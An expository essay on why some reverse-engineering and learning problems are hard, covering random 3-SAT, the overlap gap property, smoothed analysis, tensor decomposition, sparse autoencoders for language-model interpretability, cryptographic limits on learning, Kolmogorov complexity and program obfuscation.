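
A proof that a problem is NP-hard, like the one for finding rates from snapshots, needs only one family of difficult instances. For several NP-hard problems, researchers have worked out roughly which instances are difficult, and most random instances are not among them.

### Random 3-SAT

Many hardness proofs start from 3-SAT. Each of its conditions, called a clause, rules out one of the eight settings of three on/off variables. For example, "A or B or not C" rules out A off, B off and C on. To make a random formula, one picks three variables at random for each clause and tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether it gets a "not".

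In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque ran a standard backtracking search on random formulas and found that its running time depended mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. Scott Kirkpatrick and Selman published a more detailed analysis in 1994. Gamarnik (2021) recounts in *The Overlap Gap Property* that in such experiments, running times rose sharply near 4.26 clauses per variable and fell on either side.

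With two clauses per variable, a formula has so many solutions that the search soon finds one. With ten, the first few guesses usually lead to a contradiction, so the search can stop early. Near 4.26, there are few solutions or none, but a wrong guess may not cause a contradiction until after many more guesses.

This is also the ratio at which random formulas change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable. The change is abrupt because of frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution. Gamarnik (2026) explains in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that a new clause makes a solvable formula unsolvable only if all three of its variables are frozen at the wrong values. If half of all variables are frozen, the chance of this is 1 in 64. A formula with a million variables, half of them frozen, would therefore become unsolvable after at most about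 64 more clauses on average, even though it already has millions.

Ehud Friedgut proved that the change is sharp, but he did not rule out that the ratio at which it happens drifts as formulas grow. In 2026, Carenini and then an OpenAI model proved that this ratio converges to a fixed value for every clause length of three or more. Physicists' calculations put the value for 3-SAT at about 4.267. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that almost all large formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are unsolvable. The best lower bound, 3.52, is much further from the physicists' value.

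### The overlap gap property

When each clause has K variables and K is large, solutions exist up to about 2^K ln 2 clauses per variable, but all known algorithms stop finding them at about (2^K/K) ln K, according to Gamarnik's 2021 article. For K = 20, these limits are about 727,000 and 157,000. Closeness to the solvability threshold therefore can't fully explain why instances are hard.

Another explanation for the hardness is that the solutions form clusters that are far apart. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) points out that clustering suggested a reason for the hardness but did not prove it. The overlap gap property, which grew out of the same idea, does allow a proof. A problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either at most a distance ν₁ apart or at least a larger distance ν₂ apart.

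The gap defeats stable algorithms, whose answers change little when the input changes a little. For example, suppose that any two solutions of formulas with 1,000 variables differ in at most 100 variables or at least 300, even if they solve two different formulas that share some clauses. Suppose also that changing one clause changes the algorithm's answer in at most 50 variables. The proof then goes as follows:

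1. Run the algorithm on a random formula and record its answer.
2. Replace the clauses one at a time with new random ones, running the algorithm again after each replacement.
3. At the end, the formula has nothing in common with the original, and all its solutions differ from the recorded answer in at least 300 variables.
4. The difference started at zero and changed by at most 50 per step, so at some step it was between 100 and 300. No solution is at that distance, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one of the formulas.

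Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, ruled out a large class of algorithms in this way. *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) summarises their result as showing that algorithms that amount to low-degree polynomials fail above a ratio within a constant factor of the highest that known algorithms reach. The class includes local algorithms and some versions of the physicists' message-passing methods, but not Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations.

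That exception is important because Gaussian elimination easily solves k-XOR, a problem that has the overlap gap property. Each equation in k-XOR fixes whether the sum of k variables is odd or even. Changing one equation can change the whole answer, so Gaussian elimination isn't stable and the proof doesn't apply to it.

*Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) gives a second easy problem with an overlap gap, finding the shortest path between two points in a random network. The gap can depend on how the problem is formulated, and *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) gives a formulation without one. Stable algorithms can also fail for other reasons, and *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves one such failure without using a gap. An overlap gap therefore proves that stable algorithms fail on a problem,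 but it is only weak evidence that other algorithms do.

Results about random formulas also don't carry over to the reverse engineering problems that researchers have proved hard by translating 3-SAT or its relatives into them. Cubitt and colleagues' translation turns a logic puzzle into a snapshot with carefully tuned entries. A snapshot of a real molecule doesn't come from a puzzle, so even if nearly all random puzzles were easy, we couldn't infer from that how hard the molecule's snapshot is to reverse engineer.

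### Smoothed analysis

Engineered systems are not random, but they are rarely exact worst cases either, because their parameters have small accidental errors. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, introduced a measure for this situation. An adversary chooses the worst input, and then random noise shifts it slightly. If T(x) is the running time on input x, the smoothed complexity for inputs of a given size is

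max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where g is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, E is the average over g, and σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is zero, this is the worst-case complexity. As σ grows, the noise swamps the adversary's choice and the measure approaches an average-case one.

Spielman and Teng applied smoothed analysis to the simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan that satisfies a list of linear limits. The algorithm is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs. They proved that its smoothed complexity is polynomial. *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018) gives the best bound known at the time, which is proportional to d²√(log n)/σ² + d⁵(log n)^1.5 for d variables, n limits and noise of size σ. Reducing the noise tenfold therefore makes the bound at most 100 times larger.

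Suppose an algorithm takes a single number x as input and has running time 1/√|x − ½|, which grows without limit as x approaches ½. If the adversary chooses x = ½ and noise then shifts it by a uniformly random amount between −0.01 and 0.01, the average running time is only 20. But if the running time is 1/|x − ½|, the average is still infinite. For noise to help, slow inputs must be rare in every neighbourhood, and the slower they are, the rarer they must be.

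Noise makes a hard problem easier only if the difficulty depends on exact numbers. *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* reports that an optimisation problem made up of yes/no choices has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the values of the input numbers, rather than in their number of digits. Packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit is NP-hard but meets this condition.

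The snapshot problem does not have polynomial smoothed complexity unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Cubitt and colleagues' hard snapshots encode puzzles, and the measurement error they tolerate shrinks only polynomially as the puzzles grow. If an algorithm had polynomial smoothed complexity, one could solve a puzzle quickly by adding noise smaller than the tolerated error to its snapshot and running the algorithm.

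In a learning problem, the result depends on whether the noise affects the data or the hidden mechanism. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, adds it to the mechanism's parameters, assuming that they weren't chosen to make the problem hard. One example is a population of k groups, where each group's measurements scatter around its own centre in a bell-shaped distribution. With no further assumptions, finding the centres takes a number of samples exponential in k. If noise has shifted each centre slightly, and there are enough measurements per individual, tensor decomposition can find them with a polynomial number.

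### Tensor decomposition

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, here three or more. Decomposing it means splitting it into contributions from separate hidden causes. Suppose two samples contain the same two unknown dyes in different amounts. A chemist shines two lamps on each sample in turn and measures the red and green light that comes back. Each dye contributes the product of three numbers: how strongly it emits that colour, how strongly it responds to that lamp, and its concentration in the sample. The readings are:

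| | Sample 1, lamp 1 | Sample 1, lamp 2 | Sample 2, lamp 1 | Sample 2, lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Green | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Sample 1 alone doesn't identify the dyes. One dye could emit red and green in the ratio 2:3 and respond only to lamp 1, while the other emits them equally and responds only to lamp 2. Sample 1 would also fit if the first dye's ratio were 1:2 and the second dye responded to both lamps. The second sample distinguishes between these explanations.

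The usual method is known as Jennrich's algorithm, although *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) notes that the name doesn't seem to be historically correct. It works as follows:

1. Form two weighted sums of the samples' tables, using random weights. With only two samples, the tables themselves will do. Call them M₁ and M₂.
2. Multiply M₂ by the inverse of M₁. The result is a table with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 0).
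3. Find the eigenvectors of this table, which are the directions that it stretches without turning. They are (1, 2), which it stretches by a factor of 1, and (1, 1), which it stretches by a factor of 2. These are the red and green emissions of the two dyes. This is the step that fails on degenerate inputs.
4. Find the lamp responses in the same way, from the inverse of M₁ times M₂ with its rows and columns swapped. They are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Match them to the emissions by their stretch factors.
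5. Solve linear equations for the concentrations. The dyes are in the ratio 1:1 in sample 1 and 1:2 in sample 2.

Step 3 works only if the two dyes have different stretch factors. Each dye's factor is its concentration in sample 2 divided by its concentration in sample 1, so the factors are equal if the dyes are in the same proportion in both samples. Every direction is then an eigenvector, and the step reveals nothing about the dyes. Step 2 requires M₁ to have an inverse, which it doesn't if the dyes emit the same mixture of colours or respond to the lamps in the same way.

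In larger problems, the hidden causes must have linearly independent vectors along two of the dimensions, and no two causes may have parallel vectors along the third. Randomly chosen vectors meet these conditions with probability one. Real data contain errors, so the causes must also differ clearly from one another. Vijayaraghavan proves that the error the algorithm can tolerate shrinks only polynomially as two causes become more alike. A small random shift in the parameters therefore makes the algorithm reliable.

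The same algorithm can reverse engineer a hidden Markov model, a kind of finite-state machine with random transitions and outputs. The data are sets of three consecutive outputs, and each hidden state corresponds to a dye. The method takes polynomial time if the states' average outputs are linearly independent and so are the columns of the transition table. This requires each output to include at least as many measurements as there are states. Random inputs would turn the 31-state combination lock into such a model, but its only output is whether one lamp is on or off, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

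Finding the smallest number of causes that explain a tensor is NP-hard. Jennrich's algorithm handles up to n causes in an n × n × n tensor, so the hard instances must have more causes than that or break one of its conditions. Joseph Kruskal showed in 1977 that the decomposition can still be unique with up to about 3n/2 causes, or 149 for n = 100, but his proof gave no way to find it. In 2014, Vijayaraghavan and three colleagues offered $100 for settling whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists under Kruskal's condition. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026), a preprint, gives one. It assumes exact arithmetic, so it leaves open how much measurement error the algorithm can tolerate.

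With more dimensions, the number of causes can far exceed n. Vijayaraghavan treats a five-dimensional tensor as a three-dimensional one of size n² × n² × n. After small random shifts in the parameters, Jennrich's algorithm can find up to n²/2 causes, or 5,000 for n = 100. The work is polynomial in n but still heavy, since at n = 100 the investigator must estimate the tensor's ten billion entries from data.

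### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers think that a language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, are mixtures of meaningful features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that combines "muddy footprint" and "broken window" to predict the word "burglary". In this view, a layer has more features than dimensions, but only a few features are active at a time.

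Dictionary learning is the problem of finding the features from the activations alone. Each activation x is a list of N numbers, modeled as x ≈ Dz. The dictionary D has K unit-length columns, one per feature, and the code z has at most k nonzero entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to turn x into a code z and then reconstruct x as Dz. Finding the best code is NP-hard even when D is known.

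The problem becomes tractable under three conditions:

- The features are nearly orthogonal. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) requires |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| ≤ μ/√N for any two features dᵢ and dⱼ, where ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ is their inner product and μ is small.
- The codes are sparse, with k at most about √N.
- The active features form a random set, and their coefficients are as likely to be positive as negative.

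Together, these conditions let an algorithm tell whether two activations share a feature. Suppose every nonzero coefficient is +1 or −1. If two activations share no feature, their inner product is a sum of k² terms with random signs, each at most μ/√N in magnitude. The sum's magnitude is therefore typically at most about kμ/√N. One shared feature adds or subtracts 1, which is detectable if kμ/√N is well below 1. The algorithm can then group the activations that share a feature and work out the feature from the group.

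Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) allows k to be almost proportional to N for some dictionaries, though its algorithm takes slightly more than polynomial time. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) shows that the sets of active features can be almost arbitrary if a few samples have random sets. This is closer to language, where some features often occur together.

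Even a perfectly known dictionary may not determine the codes. If "red", "square" and "red square" are all features, and the third points halfway between the other two, an activation could contain either the third feature or both of the others. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. If two k-sparse codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries that D maps to zero. The left-hand inequality doesn't allow this if δ is below 1 and the property holds for vectors that sparse.

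In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested how close a real language model comes to these conditions. They used Pythia-160M, a small model, with N = 768, K = 4,096 and k = 40. The simplest guarantees don't apply because k exceeds √N, which is about 28. Another standard guarantee of unique codes requires (2k − 1)M < 1, where M is the largest inner product between two features. M is at least 0.0325 for any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, so this guarantee cannot hold for k above 15. The codes could still be unique, because the conditions for both guarantees are sufficient but not necessary.

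Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Nelson and colleagues tested whether independent training runs agree. They couldn't check the isometry inequality for every set of 40 features, because there are about 3 × 10^96 of them, so they relaxed it to cover only combinations that arise from the data. They proved that codes and dictionaries are then nearly unique if the reconstruction is good enough and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

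They compared the standard autoencoder, called TopK, with three successive changes to it. The table gives the overlap between the sets of active features in two runs, where 1 means the sets are identical. The synthetic data come from a known dictionary of random directions.

| Autoencoder | Overlap on synthetic data | Overlap on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 |
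| Plus a penalty for violating the inequality | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| Plus a more powerful encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means two runs agree on only about 23 of the 40 active features. When the data are sparse combinations of random directions, the full method gets almost perfect agreement, so the theory is sound. But on the language model, it does worse than the standard method.

The activations' poor fit to the model seems a more likely reason than the shape of the dictionary. All four autoencoders leave between 15 and 18 per cent of the activations' squared length unexplained, while the full method leaves almost none on the random directions. The dictionary's shape doesn't seem to be the main reason, because agreement between runs fell even though the penalty brought the average violation of the inequality on Pythia down from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the figure of about 0.10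 for the random directions. Nelson and colleagues suspect the training process, because the more powerful encoder reconstructs Pythia's activations best but its runs agree with each other least.

Chen and colleagues report better results for a different training method, which adjusts how often each autoencoder unit is active. They prove that the method recovers every feature if the activations come from their statistical model, which assumes sparse codes with no negative coefficients. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it found more consistent features than TopK. Consistency is necessary for finding the true features but not sufficient, because two runs can make the same mistake.

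A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that features in large language models probably can't be nearly orthogonal, because the features are correlated and the models' internal structure is complicated. It describes a workaround in which researchers fine-tune the language model together with its autoencoder and force the features to be orthogonal. Each activation then has a unique code, but the researchers have changed the model to make it easier to reverse engineer, and the original model's features remain unknown.

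## Problems believed to be hard on average

Random instances of many NP-hard problems are easy, but cryptography needs problems for which almost every instance is hard, because a cipher that protects only one message in a million is useless. Cryptographers have therefore built small mechanisms that, as far as anyone knows, nobody can work out from their behaviour. The proofs that they are hard to work out rest on unproven assumptions.

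### Small mechanisms that look random

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on most of its outputs. More exactly, some polynomial-time algorithm computes the function f. But given f(x) for a random n-bit x, every polynomial-time algorithm's chance of finding an input that produces f(x) falls below 1/n^c for every constant c, once n is large enough. Multiplying two large random primes is the best-known candidate. A large quantum computer could factor the product, but some other candidates have no known quantum attack. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

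A pseudorandom generator G turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali used these generators in *How to Construct Random Functions* to build a function with a secret key that looks random on an exponential number of inputs.

Their construction needs a generator that doubles the length of its seed. Let G₀(s) and G₁(s) be the left and right halves of G(s). The value of the function for key s and input 010 comes from three steps:

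1. Apply G to the key and keep the left half, because the first input bit is 0.
2. Apply G to the result and keep the right half, because the second bit is 1.
3. Apply G again and keep the left half, because the third bit is 0. The output is F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

The possible results form a tree with one leaf for each input. For 128-bit inputs, the tree has about 3.4 × 10^38 leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 128 uses of G. The mechanism consists of just the key and a short program.

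The function looks random to every efficient observer, even one who chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. To prove this, we first replace the two halves of G(s) with truly random strings. An observer who noticed the change could tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which we assumed no efficient observer can do. The two random strings are now fresh seeds, so we can replace the four strings below them in the same way, and so on down the tree. At the end, every leaf has its own random string, so the function is truly random.

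The lower levels of the tree contain a huge number of strings, but an observer who makes q queries sees the effects of at most q strings per level. Suppose every efficient test's chance of answering "random" differs by at most ε between the generator's output and coin tosses. Bogdanov and Rosen prove in *Pseudorandom Functions* that, with k input bits, an observer's chance of answering "random" differs by at most kqε between F_s and a random function. For 128 input bits, a million queries and an ε of 1/2^64, this bound is less than one in a hundred billion.

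Therefore, nobody can efficiently predict outputs on untried inputs either. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that a prediction method would also work as a test for randomness, because its predictions would often be right for F_s but no better than chance for a random function.

The difficulty lies in computation rather than a lack of data. Suppose a box has 128 switches and its lamp shows the first bit of F_s, where s is a 128-bit key. About 9,300 random observations are enough to rule out, with 99 per cent confidence, every key whose predictions for the lamp are wrong more than one per cent of the time. But the investigator still has to find a key that fits the observations. Trying every key at a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years, and no efficient method works if the generator is secure.

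Unlike a combination lock, this box has no simple model that is almost always right, and no efficient learner can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The result also holds for a randomly chosen key, so it applies to nearly all boxes of this type.

Bogdanov and Rosen quote a similar claim that Alan Turing made in 1950. He had written a small program in Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict new ones. Engineers today use faster designs such as the AES cipher. They trust AES because attacks on it have failed, since nobody has derived its security from a one-way function.

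### Automata and formulas that contain a decryption key

Computing a pseudorandom function requires a fairly powerful circuit. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest mechanisms that are still hard to learn, and found them by treating an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm.

In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages of her own to get as many examples as she likes of the decryption function's inputs and outputs. If she could learn that function from random examples, she could read every message sent to the key's owner.

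In the RSA cipher, the public key consists of an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Encrypting x gives r, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. The key's owner recovers x as the remainder when r^d is divided by N, where d is a secret exponent. For example, if N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7, encrypting 5 gives 26, because 5^3 = 125 = 3 × 33 + 26.

Kearns and Valiant make decryption as simple as possible by including the remainders of r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on in each example. For r = 26, the remainders of r, r² and r⁴ are 26, 16 and 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the mechanism only has to multiply these three numbers and take the remainder, which is 5. The learner has an even smaller task, which is to predict whether the message is odd or even.

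A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this multiplication. Pitt and Warmuth had shown that any efficient method of learning finite automata could also be used to learn formulas efficiently. An efficient algorithm that learned either formulas or automata from random examples, even if it predicted only slightly better than guessing, would therefore break RSA. This holds whatever form the learner's model takes. The theorem also covers shallow threshold circuits, a simple type of neural network.

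The hard automata are very large. When N has 2,048 bits, a common size in practice, each input in Kearns and Valiant's construction has about 4.2 million bits, all of which the automaton has to process. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a network protocol with 31 states will be hard to reverse engineer.

Automata become learnable again when the learner can choose the inputs, because it can then run L* with random tests in place of the teacher. L* doesn't break RSA, because its queries amount to asking the key's owner to decrypt texts the learner chooses, which an eavesdropper can't do.

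Choosing the inputs doesn't help with formulas. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed this in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* using a cipher that stays secure even if an attacker can have chosen texts decrypted. Their result also covers unions of automata, where the lamp lights if at least one of several machines would light it. Ten machines with 100 states each are equivalent to a single machine with up to 10^20 states. L* can learn that single machine, but its running time grows with the machine's number of states.

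### The smallest mechanism that fits

An investigator may want the simplest mechanism, not just a good prediction. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute K for every string, because a short program may run for any length of time before printing anything.

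The time-bounded version, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is usually a polynomial in the length of x. An algorithm can compute it by running every program up to about the length of x for t steps, but the number of these programs grows exponentially with the length of x.

The minimum circuit size problem is the circuit version of this question. Suppose an investigator has tried all 2^n settings of a box with n switches. Given the full table of answers and a number s, the problem is to decide whether a circuit with at most s gates produces the table. Checking a proposed circuit takes time polynomial in the length of the table, so the problem is in NP. Finding one by searching through every possible circuit takes far longer. For ten switches, the table has only 1,024 entries, but there are about 10^68 ways to choose and wire 20 two-input gates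 in sequence.

It is still unknown whether this problem is NP-hard. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, recounts that Leonid Levin delayed publishing his founding work on NP-completeness in the 1970s because he hoped to include a proof that it is. One possible route to a proof goes through the problem of recognising when a larger function is a simple extension of a known one. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) shows that this recognition problem is easy for the XOR function, so a proof along these lines would need a different function.

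Hirahara used randomized reductions to prove NP-hardness for two closely related problems. One is the circuit problem with an incomplete table, where the circuit may give any output for the missing settings. Rahul Ilango had already shown that this version is hard if the exponential time hypothesis is true. Hirahara's proof does not need that hypothesis, which is now in doubt.

The other problem is closer to ordinary reverse engineering. The task is to decide whether any program of a given size s, running within a given time limit, fits a given set of inputs and outputs. Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish two extreme cases. In one, an efficient program of size s predicts every output. In the other, no program up to n^ε times larger does appreciably better than guessing, even with unlimited running time. Here n is the length of each input, and ε shrinks slowly as n grows.

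In the instances that Hirahara constructed, a rule that fits is easy to find. The rule is whether the number of switches that are on in a certain set is odd or even, and Gaussian elimination finds such a set quickly. Deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same is hard. An investigator can therefore make correct predictions in these instances but may not be able to find the simplest explanation. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since proved that the puzzle underlying this result is hard to approximate within a factor close to the largest that seems possible.

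### Shortest programs and one-way functions

These NP-hardness proofs concern the worst case. For the average case, Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average", for any polynomial t at least slightly larger than the length of the string. Mildly hard means that there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all large enough n. If p(n) is n², that is at least one string in a million for n = 1,000.

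The word "mildly" matters because an approximate answer is easy to get. Fewer than one in a million 1,000-bit strings have a program more than 20 bits shorter than themselves, so an algorithm that always answers "1,000" is nearly always correct to within about 20 bits. The only hard parts are computing the exact value and recognizing the few strings that have a short program.

To get a one-way function from this difficulty, Liu and Pass use a function that takes a number ℓ and a long string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting this function means finding a program of length ℓ that prints a given text z. Anyone who could do that could compute K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, … until the inversion succeeded.

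Liu and Pass show by counting that an inverter that rarely fails on this function's outputs also rarely fails on random strings. Every n-bit string z has a program of at most n + c bits for some constant c, so the function produces z with at least a probability proportional to 1/(n2^n). A random n-bit string equals z with probability 1/2^n, which is only about n times larger, so failures are at most about n times as common on random strings as on the function's outputs.

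The proof in the other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Each of the generator's outputs has a short program, made up of the seed and the generator's code, while random strings don't. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string could tell the two apart. But an algorithm that is allowed some mistakes could be wrong on every pseudorandom string, because these strings are so rare. For example, a generator that stretches 900 bits to 1,000 produces at most one in 2^100 of the 1,000-bit strings.

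Liu and Pass solve this problem with a generator that adds only O(log n) bits to its seed and preserves almost all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with few errors must be right on many of them.

Most random strings have no mechanism worth finding, so this theorem is not directly about the data scientists collect. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes later work that replaces random strings with strings from any distribution that an efficient program can sample. In that version, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating Kolmogorov complexity is hard on average for some such distribution.

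### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows how to derive the existence of one-way functions from the assumption that P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds to show what could lie between the two claims. Nobody has since proved which of these worlds is ours.

| World | NP problems in the worst case | NP problems on average | One-way functions | Public-key ciphers |
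|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | easy | no | no |
| Heuristica | hard | easy | no | no |
| Pessiland | hard | hard | no | no |
| Minicrypt | hard | hard | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | hard | hard | yes | yes |

In Algorithmica, a computer could take a human expert's inputs and outputs and find the simplest program that reproduces them. It could copy a secret cipher just as easily from a few samples.

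In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. For most purposes this would be as good as Algorithmica, but Impagliazzo describes two exceptions. In the first, each solution leads to the next problem, and each problem takes twice as long to solve as it took to reach. If the first problem takes a day to think up, it takes two days to solve. The second is then reached after three days and takes six to solve, and the tenth takes over 100 years. The other exception is designing minimal circuits. A method that works for most circuits might still fail on the minimal ones, which are the ones an engineer wants.

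In Pessiland, problems can be hard on average, but nobody can create a hard problem together with its solution. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) calls this the worst of the five worlds, but it has an advantage for reverse engineering. Impagliazzo notes that without one-way functions, a general method could learn the behaviour of an unknown algorithm from its inputs and outputs in polynomial time on average, as long as the inputs come from a distribution one can sample.

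Hidden mechanisms that are typically unpredictable can therefore exist only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Proving a reverse engineering problem NP-hard would not show that we live in either world, because even together with a proof that P is smaller than NP, it would rule out only Algorithmica. Impagliazzo considers Cryptomania closest to the real world because nobody has found an efficient way to break the main public-key ciphers on an ordinary computer, but he calls the evidence fragile.

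One way to rule out Heuristica would be to translate every instance of an NP-complete problem into typical ones. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) shows that the simplest translations, which choose all their typical instances before seeing any answers, can do this only if a certain hierarchy of complexity classes collapses. Most researchers believe that hierarchy is infinite.

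Hirahara got around this obstacle for the smallest-circuit problem in *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP* (2018). He proved that a rough estimate of circuit size is easy to compute for every table if and only if it is easy to compute on average. The estimate must be within a factor of 2^((1−ε)n), where n is the number of switches and ε is some constant above zero. If someone also proved that computing this estimate is NP-hard, Heuristica would be impossible.

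Such a proof may not exist. In *New Insights on the (Non-)Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems*, Allender and Hirahara showed that if one-way functions exist, computing a slightly rougher estimate is neither easy nor NP-complete. Another way to exclude Heuristica would be to extend Hirahara's 2022 result on fitting programs to data by widening the gap between the two program sizes from n^ε to 1.01n.

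Ruling out Heuristica would not be enough to prove that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass point out that Hirahara's 2018 theorem concerns hardness only against algorithms that never give a wrong answer but may sometimes give none. Their own theorem needs hardness against algorithms that may be wrong. The difference is large for random 3-SAT formulas with 1,000 clauses per variable. Nearly all of these are unsatisfiable, so always answering "no" is almost always right, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm that can confirm that most of them are unsatisfiable without ever making a mistake.

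### Programs that hide a secret from their readers

A pseudorandom function is hard to predict only while its key is secret. Someone who can read its program can normally read the key. Obfuscation is meant to prevent this by rewriting the program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined a very strong form of program obfuscation, called virtual black-box obfuscation. It requires that a reader can efficiently learn nothing from the obfuscated program that they couldn't also learn by running it on inputs of their choice without seeing the code. Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for all programs.

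Barak and colleagues' counterexample uses two long secret strings, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and otherwise outputs zero. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly see only zeros, so they can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs zero. But someone who has C's code can give it to D, which outputs 1. Rewriting C doesn't prevent this, because the new version still turns α into β. Barak and colleagues also combine C and D into a single program.

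This theorem rules out a universal obfuscator, but it doesn't imply that a careful reader can work out the secrets in every program. The counterexample is also contrived, since it depends on a program that tests other programs for a secret. Bogdanov and Rosen mention that pseudorandom functions provide more natural examples under an even stricter definition of obfuscation.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and behave identically, no efficient reader should be able to tell which one was obfuscated. If a lamp lights only when three switches are on, a reader of the obfuscated circuit couldn't tell which two switches the original circuit combined first, but could still find out which switches matter by trying them.

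Indistinguishability is weak protection by itself. If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could replace every program with the smallest equivalent one. Programs with the same behaviour would then become identical, which meets the definition, but the result would often be easier to understand than the original.

This kind of obfuscation can, however, hide a key inside a published program when combined with one-way functions. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used this to turn a pseudorandom function F into a public-key cipher. The published program contains the key s. To encrypt a message m, it takes a random string r, computes t = G(r), and outputs t together with m scrambled by F_s(t). The owner of s can compute F_s(t) and unscramble the message.

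The proof that readers of the program can't decrypt messages uses a "punctured" key, which computes the function on every input except one. In the tree for three-bit inputs, the strings at positions 1, 00 and 011 are enough to compute every leaf except 010, and the missing value still looks random. The proof then has three steps:

1. Replace t in the encrypted message with a truly random string. No efficient reader notices, because the generator's outputs look random.
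2. A random string is almost never an output of G, so the program never needs F_s(t) for this t. A program with a key punctured at t therefore behaves identically, and a reader can't tell which of the two is inside the obfuscated code.
3. The punctured key reveals nothing useful about F_s(t), so the message stays hidden.

The reader can inspect every instruction in this program, run it and alter it, but still can't do what the key's owner can. So having a mechanism's full description doesn't guarantee that an investigator can efficiently extract what it contains.

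The assumptions behind this have become more credible. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first plausible method for indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based one on well-studied assumptions. Obfuscating a program this way makes it far too slow for ordinary use. If secure obfuscation exists, it also limits what anyone can prove about the difficulty of finding smallest circuits. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, show that even roughly estimating the size of the smallest circuit is then not NP-complete under reductions that also translate solutions.

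None of this makes ordinary source code hard to understand. An obfuscator deliberately transforms a program and adds a great deal of computation to it, and writing or compiling a program normally does neither.

### Manufactured and accidental hardness

Most of these hard instances are made by drawing a key at random and building it into a mechanism designed to conceal it. Under the stated assumptions, this proves that an efficient process can produce small mechanisms that are nearly all hard to reverse engineer. It doesn't show that a process with a purpose other than concealment would ever produce a hard one.

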